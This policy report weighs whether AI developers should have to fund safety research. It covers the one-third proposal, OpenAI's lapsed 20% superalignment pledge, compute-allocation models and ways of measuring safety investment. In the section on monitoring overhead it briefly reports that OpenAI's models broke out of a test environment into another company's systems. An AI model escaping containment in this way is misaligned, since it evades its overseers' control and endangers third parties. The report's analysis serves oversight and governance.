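Disinformation is harder because someone has to decide what is false. The action plan says government policy should not interfere with free speech. That is a serious objection to officials asking companies for filters that judge political claims, but a weak one to research on whether AI made a particular video, which requires no political judgement. In 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke publicly about scammers who used AI-generated videos of him to persuade fans to send money. Removing disinformation entirely from an official list could also discourage work on that kind of fraud.

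None of these changes forbids developers from studying bias or disinformation. The order covers federal purchasing, and in it the White House wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The changes may affect public science more. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, which raised questions about how NIST would study and evaluate powerful systems.

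It is too early to tell whether the changes have reduced fairness research. The number of fairness papers at the six conferences still rose in 2025. American papers on responsible AI fell from 788 to 394 while Chinese ones rose from 322 to 812, but those figures also include papers on privacy, security and explainability. Researchers had also probably begun much of the work before the policy changed.

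Businesses that use AI seem to be paying less attention to bias. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations actively working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% in 2024 to 22% in 2025. The survey doesn't explain the fall. If customers and the US government both ask about bias less often, developers have less commercial reason to study it, and their 2023 promise becomes a more important reason to continue.

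## Whether developers should have to pay, and how much

No major law requires AI developers to pay for research on interpretability, fairness, security or misuse. The argument that they should have to pay has four premises:

1. The research is needed, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably safe.
2. Companies left alone will fund too little of it, because others share the benefit and rivals do not wait.
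3. Developers have the models, computing power and staff that the research requires.
4. Those who create a risk should bear the cost of reducing it.

A person could accept all of these and still oppose a fixed amount, because none of them leads to a number.

### Whether the research is needed

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), makes the best-known case for the research. It argues that developers cannot solve problems such as opaque decision-making by training bigger models with more computing power. Existing tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. The paper estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and it admits that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time.

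The share of publications is weak evidence by itself, since a field might need few papers. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that more capable models did not reliably have better safeguards is more persuasive.

Critics reply that safety research can also make AI more capable, which may bring the dangers sooner. For example, training models on human ratings began partly as safety research, and it helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

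In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator has to choose a rule before it knows how productive safety research will be. Among the rules Gan tested, committing early to constant shares sacrificed little as long as safety work did not also advance capability. The size of any such boost to capability mattered more than uncertainty about how well the safety research would work.

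Research of this kind can also make models more capable, but the size of this side effect probably varies a lot by subject. Research on protecting weights from theft does almost nothing to make a model smarter, while research on why a model reasons badly may quickly lead to one that reasons better. The side effect is therefore a good reason to choose subjects carefully, but not to refuse funding altogether.

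### Whether companies would fund it anyway

Suppose six developers could all use a new method for detecting deception in models. The research would cost $10 million and be worth $4 million to each developer. The total value to them would be $24 million, but any developer that paid for it alone would lose $6 million. Each has a reason to wait for another to pay, and no one's accounts include the benefit to the public.

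Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* similarly argues that commercial incentives for basic safety science are often weaker than those for improving products, especially when the benefits are widely spread or far off. It calls the results a global public good.

Companies have commercial reasons to fund some of this work. Harmful answers can lose customers and lead to lawsuits, Anthropic hoped to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations, and filters that use less computing power save money. But these reasons apply mostly to research that will soon improve a product. They are much weaker for explanations that would help a rejected loan applicant, or for protections that would survive in a model anyone can download.

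People disagree about how much companies already do. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Two months later, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety and security committee, testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI alone (Lopatto and Field, 2026). His total included teams that build guardrails and investigate incidents, so much of the gap may come from whom he and Olson counted.

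Competition gives companies another reason to hold back on funding this research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that some of the companies that weakened their pledges to pause development cited what their competitors might do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have since supported a slowdown, but only if rivals in several countries stop at the same time, and no company has offered to go first. This is indirect evidence about research budgets, because a pause costs a company far more than a larger safety team.

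Gan's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much a laboratory would be delayed by giving more computing power to safety research. The laboratory in the model starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing power. If the laboratory doubled its safety share to 10% by cutting capability research to 45%, capability research would run at √(45/50), or about 95%, of its former speed. Because computing power keeps growing during the 18 months, the laboratory would finish only about 18 days later.

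A company in a close race might still refuse to lose 18 days if its rivals lost none. A duty on every American developer would remove that disadvantage within the United States, but not against China. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals from the research group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. If both estimates are roughly right, the country could absorb the delay from a modest duty more easily than one company could absorb the delay from acting alone.

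### Whether developers should do the work

Outsiders cannot study the internals of a closed model without its developer's help, and few universities have enough computing power to experiment on the largest models. Schmidt Sciences notes that leading laboratories do most of the safety research on such models.

A company is a poor judge of its own faults. A researcher who finds a serious flaw may delay a product that colleagues have spent a year building, and the people who approve the researcher's budget want to sell it. The company also chooses which questions to study, so it might fund ten studies of how users trick its chatbot and none on whether the chatbot should have gone on sale.

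The reply is that developers can pay for research without controlling it. Drug companies pay for trials of their own medicines, but a regulator decides whether the results are good enough. A developer could likewise pay into a fund that chooses its own projects, and give the researchers access to the developer's models. The AI Futures Project has proposed letting companies meet a safety requirement by donating computing power to outside non-profits.

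Funding would be of limited use for research on closed models unless researchers also had access to them. Developers of open-weight models already provide that access. Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, told Axios that the index penalises open models, and that models anyone can scrutinise are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Its point about access is fair, but Mistral could publish its weights and still leave all the work of studying them to others.

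### Who should bear the cost

A familiar principle in environmental policy is that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. This is fair to people who don't benefit from the product, and it gives the company a reason to choose less dangerous designs. The principle fits AI less well than pollution because some of the harm comes from criminals who misuse a system. Still, the developer decides what the system can do and how well to protect it.

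Small developers may be unable to pay for useful research, because a project often costs as much for a small company as for a large one. If a start-up spent $20 million a year on AI research and development, a 5% duty would cost it $1 million. That would pay for a few researchers but not for the programmes of more than $10 million that O'Brien and colleagues recommend for securing models.

One option is to exempt companies below a certain size, as California does with its $500 million revenue threshold, or to let them pay a small amount into a shared fund. But a small company can release a dangerous model, and if it cannot afford the research needed to make that model safe, it should not release it. An exemption therefore makes more sense for small developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones.

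Even a large developer's customers bear some of the burden of its safety work. Gan compares the two likely sources of extra computing power for safety. The developer can take it from customers, who then get less service now but better models on the original schedule, or from capability research, in which case customers keep their service but wait longer for better models.

Gan finds that, with the model's other assumptions unchanged, taking the computing power from capability research is cheaper than taking it from paying customers once capability research uses more than about 64% of the total. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, Gan's results favour a slight slowdown in capability research over charging customers more or serving them less.

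In Gan's main example, customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would normally receive over the 18-month period. The extra safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The starting figures are assumptions, so the example does not show that safety research would cut the risk by this much. It is more useful for comparing ways to pay.

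### Paying for effort or for results

Governments don't usually tell manufacturers how much to spend on safety research. American aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour, and a manufacturer that finds a cheap way to meet the limit keeps the savings. A spending rule gives a company no such reward. It could also penalize a developer that solved a problem with a $1 million study while accepting a rival that spent $50 million and failed.

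Requiring results would be better if regulators could measure them. They can for some narrow products, but there is no agreed method for calculating the chance that an advanced AI system will cause a catastrophe. The research is supposed to help produce better methods, so a government that waited for them before requiring any research might wait a long time.

Under a results rule described by the AI Futures Project, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require the company to stay below a limit, perhaps a 1% chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover. The group thinks this is probably the best system in the long run. But it warns that companies would press assessors for favourable estimates, and that a rule based on near-term risk might give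 companies too little reason to fund research with distant benefits. The second weakness is a good argument for having some spending requirement alongside a results rule.

Bengio and colleagues want more money for research, and they also want developers to present a "safety case" before taking serious risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence that others can test, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. They would also hold developers legally responsible for foreseeable, preventable harms, which would give companies another reason to invest.

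The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed in August 2026 that if automated AI research crossed a defined risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the dangerous activities into safer uses or safety research. This avoids burdening companies while the risk is low. However, if companies waited for the threshold, they would start too late on research that takes five or ten years, as Amodei expected interpretability to take.

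Any quota also encourages developers to relabel other work as safety research. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on AI research and describes $30 million of it as safety research. If a law then required 10%, the developer could find the missing $70 million by renaming existing work on filters, product testing and reliability, without changing any of its research. An inspector would struggle to object, because much of that work does improve safety.

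To discourage companies from spending their safety allocation on capability research, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring them to publish the resulting work. A company that cheated would pay the full cost of the research and then have to share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is easier than deciding whether each project is really about safety.

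Publication could also lead a company to keep its newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its actual products. Some security findings are too dangerous to release. The group would allow exceptions for sensitive code and let researchers ask auditors to approve others. It would set the minimum at about 5% of computing power at first, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and later raise it to perhaps 25%. Of the quota designs discussed here, this one deals best with relabelling, because it doesn't depend on a perfect definition of safety.

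### Public, philanthropic and pooled money

Governments could pay for the research themselves. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and robustness against attack. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, would lead it with help from the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Science Foundation. The plan gave no budget. Still, two successive administrations have supported work on interpretability and robustness, though they disagreed about much else, including research on bias.

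In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It began with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. Its backers included the Canadian government, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and by February 2026 total funding had reached about £27 million. The project is therefore partly a pooled fund, in which a public body chooses the research and developers supply some of the money.

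Philanthropists have also offered funding. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. A foundation can support work that no company would profit from and no government has requested. But it can change its priorities, and it usually can't make a developer give grantees access to its models.

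Four leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a shared AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the companies and four philanthropic donors together committed over $10 million to independent researchers at universities, institutes and start-ups. The money was mainly for better ways to test the most capable models. If all eight donors had given equal amounts, each company would have paid about $1.25 million.

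The whole AI Safety Fund would cover about 3% of the cost of a $300 million AI system, so grants on this scale cannot pay for many experiments as large as a commercial training run.

Taxpayers and philanthropists also have no special responsibility for a risk that profitable companies create. If public grants replaced research that a developer would otherwise have funded, the public would be saving the company money. The argument for a duty best fits an arrangement in which developers supply most of the money and all of the access, while someone else chooses much of the research. The Alignment Project comes closest to this, but developers join it voluntarily and decide how much to give.

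### One third of what

The call for one third began with an open letter in October 2023. Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* reported that the letter asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety. Later that month IDAIS (2023), a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists near Oxford, asked leading developers to commit at least one third, and governments to fund safety and governance research at universities and non-profits in at least the same proportion.

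In the version of the open letter that *Science* published, Bengio and colleagues ask major technology companies and public funders for at least a third of their "AI R&D budget". Large technology companies also do research on phones, warehouses and computer chips, so their total research budgets can be much larger. A company that spent $15 billion of its $40 billion research budget on AI would be asked for at least $5 billion. Verdict reported the request as a third of *total* research budgets, which for the same company would be more than $13 billion, or nearly all of its AI research budget.

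The funding that Bengio and colleagues request in *Science* would also cover more than what is usually meant by "safety". It includes research on oversight, robustness, interpretability, bias, dangerous abilities and defences against AI-enabled attacks, as well as work to ensure "AI safety and ethical use". IDAIS asked for a third to go to "AI safety" alone. A company that did a lot of work on bias could therefore come much closer to meeting the *Science* request than the IDAIS one.

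Bengio and colleagues justify the one-third figure only by saying it would be "comparable to" funding for AI capabilities. But if a company spent one third of its AI research budget on safety and the rest on capabilities, capabilities would get twice as much. Equal funding would require half the budget. A third would be equal only if another third went to work that was neither safety nor capabilities, and the paper does not describe such a split.

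The other evidence in the paper, such as the small share of publications on safety, supports spending more but doesn't show how much more. Justifying a third would require estimating how much each extra dollar reduces the risk and where the gains start to shrink. If the first 10% of the budget solved most of the solvable problems, the remaining 23% would do more good elsewhere, but even a third might be too little if the problems were very hard and the danger very large.

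Companies might also struggle to spend so much money well. A developer that now spends 3% of its AI research budget on safety would need to increase that spending elevenfold, and it might not find enough skilled researchers. Computing power could replace some of them. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human and run it on a very large scale, which would let a company spend far more without hiring proportionally more people.

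The University of Oxford (2024) noted that the paper's coauthors included the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and writers of standard textbooks on AI and machine learning. Their standing lends weight to the warning, but it does not make up for the missing calculation behind the one-third figure. That figure is best understood as a demand that safety become one of a developer's main activities. A government that wrote it into law would need a better reason for the exact number.

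### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI made a much more specific promise. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

The words "secured to date" limit OpenAI's promise considerably. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would owe 20 units, spread over four years. If it secured another 900 units in that time, the 20 units would be only 2% of the total. Many readers probably took the promise to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would ever have, which in this example would be 200 units.

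OpenAI called the new team its main bet for basic research but expected many other teams to contribute, so strictly it promised the computing power to the problem and not only to the team. It also wrote that the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, which means product safety should not have counted towards the 20%.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

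A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Six people familiar with the team's work said it got its computing power through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for more between reviews, managers routinely refused. The team did publish research on how a weaker model might control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

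The same source said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 5% in each of the four years, or 1–2% a year for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. OpenAI therefore has a technical defence, because nobody could show in May 2024 that it had missed a deadline in July 2027. The defence is weak because the company had already disbanded the team it had called its main bet. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares, but there were several, and Leike's public complaint supports their account.

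OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reports that the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. A reasonable argument for this is that safety researchers may have more influence on a model if they work beside the people building it. But the move also made the 20% harder to trace, because no single team would now receive it.

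On 1 August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". In the post, which appears in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, he presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but the wording had changed in several ways.

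| | July 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | At least 20% |
| Share of what | Computing power secured by July 2023 | "The computing resources" |
| Period | Four years | None given |
| Purpose | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Safety efforts across the company |

OpenAI's 2024 promise could be much larger than its 2023 promise, because the company's computing power has grown since 2023. It is also much easier to meet, because the 2024 wording would count a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice as a safety effort. Such a filter did not count toward the 2023 promise. A company could increase the computing power it counts as safety by running more filters as it gained customers, without doing more research.

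In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which found that OpenAI's superalignment team had received only about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". In the trial the following month, Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the disbanded team's research. His testimony suggests that some of the work continued, but his headcount does not show how much computing power that work received.

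Another 20% figure, easily confused with the pledge, appeared in August 2026. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, OpenAI began monitoring its riskiest work more closely. This added about 20% to the compute used by that work, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), so monitoring takes up about a sixth of the new total. That is a serious expense, and it could count as a safety effort under Altman's 2024 wording. But it is an operating expense, applies to only part of the company's work, and doesn't replace the research OpenAI promised in 2023.

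### Fixed shares by late 2026

By early December 2026, no developer appeared to have committed a fixed share of its budget or computing power to safety research in terms that outsiders could check. OpenAI had come closest with its 20% pledge, but it had not published figures showing that it met either version of the pledge.

In October 2026, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new fund for the public good, and more if the company's value rises enough, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund could give money to non-profits, make payments to particular groups of people or help workers displaced by AI. Anthropic could also support safety research through it, but has not promised to. The commitment shows that a developer can voluntarily accept a fixed percentage, even with a stock-market listing approaching.

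Companies face little outside pressure to name the share of their money or computing power that they will spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute grades them on 37 indicators, including their technical safety research and their support for outside researchers, but none of the indicators measures that share. The AI Futures Project has suggested that the US government and companies start with a trial minimum of 5–20% of computing power for safety. A trial could show how much such a rule costs and how often companies try to relabel other work as safety research. Neither the one-third proposal nor OpenAI's pledge has provided this information.

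## How research investment is measured

Any rule that sets the share of a budget for safety, whether a third or 20%, needs an agreed way to calculate that share, and none exists yet. A developer can measure inputs (the money, staff and computing power that go into research), outputs (such as papers and software tools) or outcomes (changes in how safe its systems are). The results can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same company in the same year.

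Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on AI research, $8 billion of it on computing power and $2 billion on 2,000 research staff. Its safety teams make up 10% of those staff, use 2% of the computing power and write 35% of the papers the company publishes. The teams cost $200 million in pay and $160 million in computing power, for a total of $360 million, or 3.6% of the research budget.

The developer uses another 10% of its computing power to train its model to behave well, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. This costs $800 million. If this training counts as safety research, the total rises to $1.16 billion, or 11.6% of the budget.

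| Measure | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Computing power used by safety teams | 2% |
| Money spent on safety teams | 3.6% |
| Research staff | 10% |
| Money, including training the model to behave well | 11.6% |
| Published papers | 35% |

All five figures are correct. A critic of the company could quote 2% and its press office 35%, and neither would be lying.

The $800 million is hard to classify, since such training also makes a chatbot easier to sell. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) accept that there is no clear boundary between research on safety and on capabilities. A developer could reasonably include the training or leave it out, but it should say which and do the same every year.

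### Money

The G7 code uses the word "investment", and money is the obvious way to measure it because salaries, chips and university grants can then be added together. The total shows how much a company spent on the research, but not whether the research was good.

The safety share also changes with the balance between staff and computing power. If the invented developer doubled its spending on computing power to $16 billion and changed nothing else, its safety teams' 2% would be worth $320 million instead of $160 million. Total safety spending would go from $360 million to $520 million, but the share would drop from 3.6% to 2.9%. Let *a* be the fraction of the research budget that goes on staff, *s* the safety teams' share of staff and *c* their share of computing power. Then:

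safety share of spending = *as* + (1 − *a*)*c*

As research depends more on machines, *a* shrinks and the result gets closer to *c*. A company that hires many safety researchers but gives them few chips will, probably fairly, score steadily worse on this measure.

A company can inflate the figure by valuing resources above their cost. The invented developer might value its safety teams' computing power at what customers would pay, say twice what it costs. It would then report $520 million of safety spending, or 5.2% of an unchanged $10 billion budget, without doing any more research. Grants of free model access can be overstated in the same way, since $10 million of access at list price may cost the developer far less. A company can also announce a five-year pledge as if it were one year's spending.

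### What the accounts disclose

Audited accounts are harder to inflate because misleading investors carries legal penalties. But US accounting rules only require a listed company to report its total spending on research and development, not how much it spends on each subject.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, does not appear to give a separate figure for safety research. It was the best chance so far of finding one, because Anthropic does little except AI. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 but no amount for safety. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* also gives no amount for safety, though it counted about 80 pages of risk factors in a main text of 261 pages.

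The closest thing to a research figure is a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying economic disruption, mentioned in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That research concerns jobs and the economy rather than the safety of Anthropic's models, though a company could argue that it falls under "societal risks" in the White House and G7 texts. If the invented developer already spent $200 million a year on such studies and counted them as safety research, its safety share would rise from 3.6% to 5.6%.

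*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through press reports, not a filing. They show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. Even complete accounts might not show how much a company spends on each kind of research, because a cloud supplier's bill shows what the company paid for chips but not which team used them.

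### Staff

Headcounts are easy to understand, and outsiders can estimate them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that non-profit research groups start with public sources on how many researchers each company employs. Skilled people are also scarce, so the number working on safety is some evidence of a company's priorities.

Headcount does not measure how much computing power researchers have. The hypothetical developer's 200 safety researchers make up 10% of its staff but have 2% of its computing power, so each has about a fifth of the company average. Members of OpenAI's superalignment team complained of a similar shortage.

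Job titles make headcounts easy to inflate. If 200 of a developer's 2,000 research staff work on safety, its safety share is 10%. Counting another 200 of those staff, engineers who maintain its filters, would double the share to 20%. The share also depends on the comparison group. If the company has 6,000 employees in all, the original 200 are only 3.3% of the workforce.

These problems are old, and a careful definition would fix most of them. A newer problem is that models now do part of the research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

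Anthropic's estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that the industry has no standard method.

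The 26% is rough, but it shows that a count of people leaves out a large and growing part of the labour. It doesn't mean that Claude replaced 26% of the researchers. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is nearly six agents per employee, although one agent may do a much smaller job than one person.

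Suppose agents at the invented developer do as much work as another 3,000 researchers. If the company assigns 2% of that work to safety, matching safety's share of computing power, safety gets the equivalent of 60 more people. Its total is then 260 out of 5,000, or 5.2% of all research labour. If the company assigns 20%, safety gets the equivalent of 600 more people, for a total of 800, or 16%. Safety staff make up 10% of the headcount in both cases.

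One could try to correct for this by multiplying the number of staff by some measure of how much AI helps them. The best evidence for such a multiplier comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluation group METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup, according to a summary by the website Globaia. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

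The multiplier also may not apply to safety. It describes progress on well-specified tasks, and Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure. But agents can do very well on safety problems that have a clear score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety project in which AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap using about $18,000 of computing power, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. The agents' work would add no staff and almost nothing to a budget, so a company could do much more of it with little change in its headcount or spending.

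Chan and colleagues propose tracking other quantities alongside headcount, including how researchers divide their time and the "capital share" of research spending, which is the part spent on computing rather than people. The invented developer's capital share is 80%. A rise would suggest that machines were doing more of the research, but it would not show which research they were doing.

Someone still has to understand what the agents did and notice when it is wrong, so headcount's one remaining use is to show how many people can do that. A company that automated its safety research and cut the team from 200 people to 20 might produce more results but have far fewer people able to check them.

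### Computing power

How a laboratory divides its computing power may be the best single guide to its priorities, since a chip running a safety experiment cannot train the next product at the same time. This measure also includes the work of AI agents, which headcounts leave out.

Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026. For research done by AI, the share was 12%. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally.

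That is a good rule for doubtful cases because it works against the company's interest in a high number, but it still leaves room for judgement. The hypothetical developer would have to exclude its $800 million of training if it thought the training helped safety and capabilities equally, but could include all of it if it decided that safety benefited slightly more.

One week is a short sample, and safety's share of computing power can change even when the amount of safety work doesn't. If safety used 6 units out of 100 one week, and a large training run doubled all other use to 188 units the next, safety's share would fall to about 3%. A company that chose its own week could choose one with little other computing. Anthropic says it will publish its measurements regularly, which would reduce this problem if the weeks were fixed in advance or the figures covered whole quarters.

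The share also depends on the total used to calculate it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a disclosure in which 64% of a company's computing power goes to capability research, 4% to other research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to filters that catch misuse, with most of the rest idle. The other research, which includes safety, is 4% of all computing power but about 6% of the computing power used for research. Adding the filters brings it to 8% of all computing power, though the filters are part of operating the service rather than research.

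Chip-hours can also mislead, because some chips do much more work per hour than others. Suppose a company gave its safety teams 10% of its chip-hours, but on old chips that did a fifth as much work per hour as its other chips. The teams would have only about 2% of the company's computing power. The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore proposes a log that would record the type of chip along with the hours.

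The most serious weakness is that companies can relabel capabilities work as safety research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that companies could not evade by reframing their work. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition and that it is safer to count doubtful work as capabilities. Their aim was to limit capabilities research, but the same preference would suit a measure of safety research, where companies face the same temptation.

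Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could misdescribe the computing power its auditors can see or use some that they cannot. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be precise enough to tell whether a company had cut capability research from 64% of its computing power to 20%, but it might be too imprecise to measure small safety budgets. If the error were six percentage points of all computing power, it would be three times the invented developer's entire safety share.

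Even a perfectly accurate measure of the computing power used for safety research would undervalue some good work, because Anthropic notes that part of this research relies more on human expertise.

### Papers

Papers are the easiest research output to count because anyone can find them. But companies choose what to publish, and they have more reason to hide a method that makes models more capable than one that makes them safer.

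Suppose a developer completes 500 research projects in a year, 50 of them on safety. It publishes 35 of the safety studies and 65 of the others, so safety makes up 10% of its projects but 35% of its papers. If it published only 35 of the other studies, the safety share of its papers would rise to 50%, though it had done no more safety research. It could also raise that share by splitting one safety study into three papers.

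Published counts differ in what they include. The oldest and broadest, by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown, found that safety made up 2% of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). The researchers used a database of 260 million scholarly articles and counted a paper as safety research if experts would consider it highly relevant to the topic. They included subjects such as bias as well as extreme risks. Of 172,621 papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, 5% were on safety, compared with 1% for China.

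This is now mostly of historical interest because much of the research predates ChatGPT. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. OpenAI didn't appear as a major contributor, which reflects how it published more than its importance.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers concerned safety and reliability, including how products behave after release. They reported 1,178 such papers out of 9,439, or 12.5%.

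The total of 9,439 papers is a little uncertain. The study's breakdown lists 6,104 academic and 2,157 corporate papers under "all generative AI", which comes to 8,261. Adding the 1,178 safety papers gives exactly 9,439. Either the breakdown leaves out the safety papers or the total includes them twice. If the total includes them twice, the share of safety papers would be about 14%.

For most comparisons, Strauss and colleagues credit each institution with a fraction of a paper equal to its share of the paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

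The companies do worse on certain subjects. Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers for words connected with high-risk uses and found them in only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The universities published about 2.3 papers for every corporate one overall, but 53 to the companies' 9 on medical uses and 53 to 8 on misinformation. Only 6 corporate papers dealt with how systems influence people's behaviour, for example through flattery or persuasion, and only 2 with copyright. Research on ethics and bias was also much more prominent at the universities.

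Keyword searches are crude. The medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a study that mentioned only patients. Only about a quarter of the medical papers it found concerned safety or reliability. Still, the same search covered both groups, and a few missed papers can't explain a sixfold difference on medicine and misinformation. Companies may have done more of this work than they published, particularly where the results could help someone suing them.

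Counting citations instead of papers gives more weight to work that other researchers refer to often. The companies' papers averaged 78 citations and the universities' 22. But one famous paper can make up a large share of the total. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked OpenAI's best-known paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised their total for OpenAI, 17,709, by nearly three-quarters.

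Delaney and colleagues asked the narrower question of how companies divide their safety research among different fields. They found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They counted a paper if one of the companies published it on its website or employed its first author, and they assigned each paper to the single field that fitted it best.

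Better ways of using human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, mechanistic interpretability for 24%, robustness for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. Each remaining field had three papers or fewer. One paper was about building models with planted flaws, and none were about interactions between AI systems or the control of models that developers don't trust.

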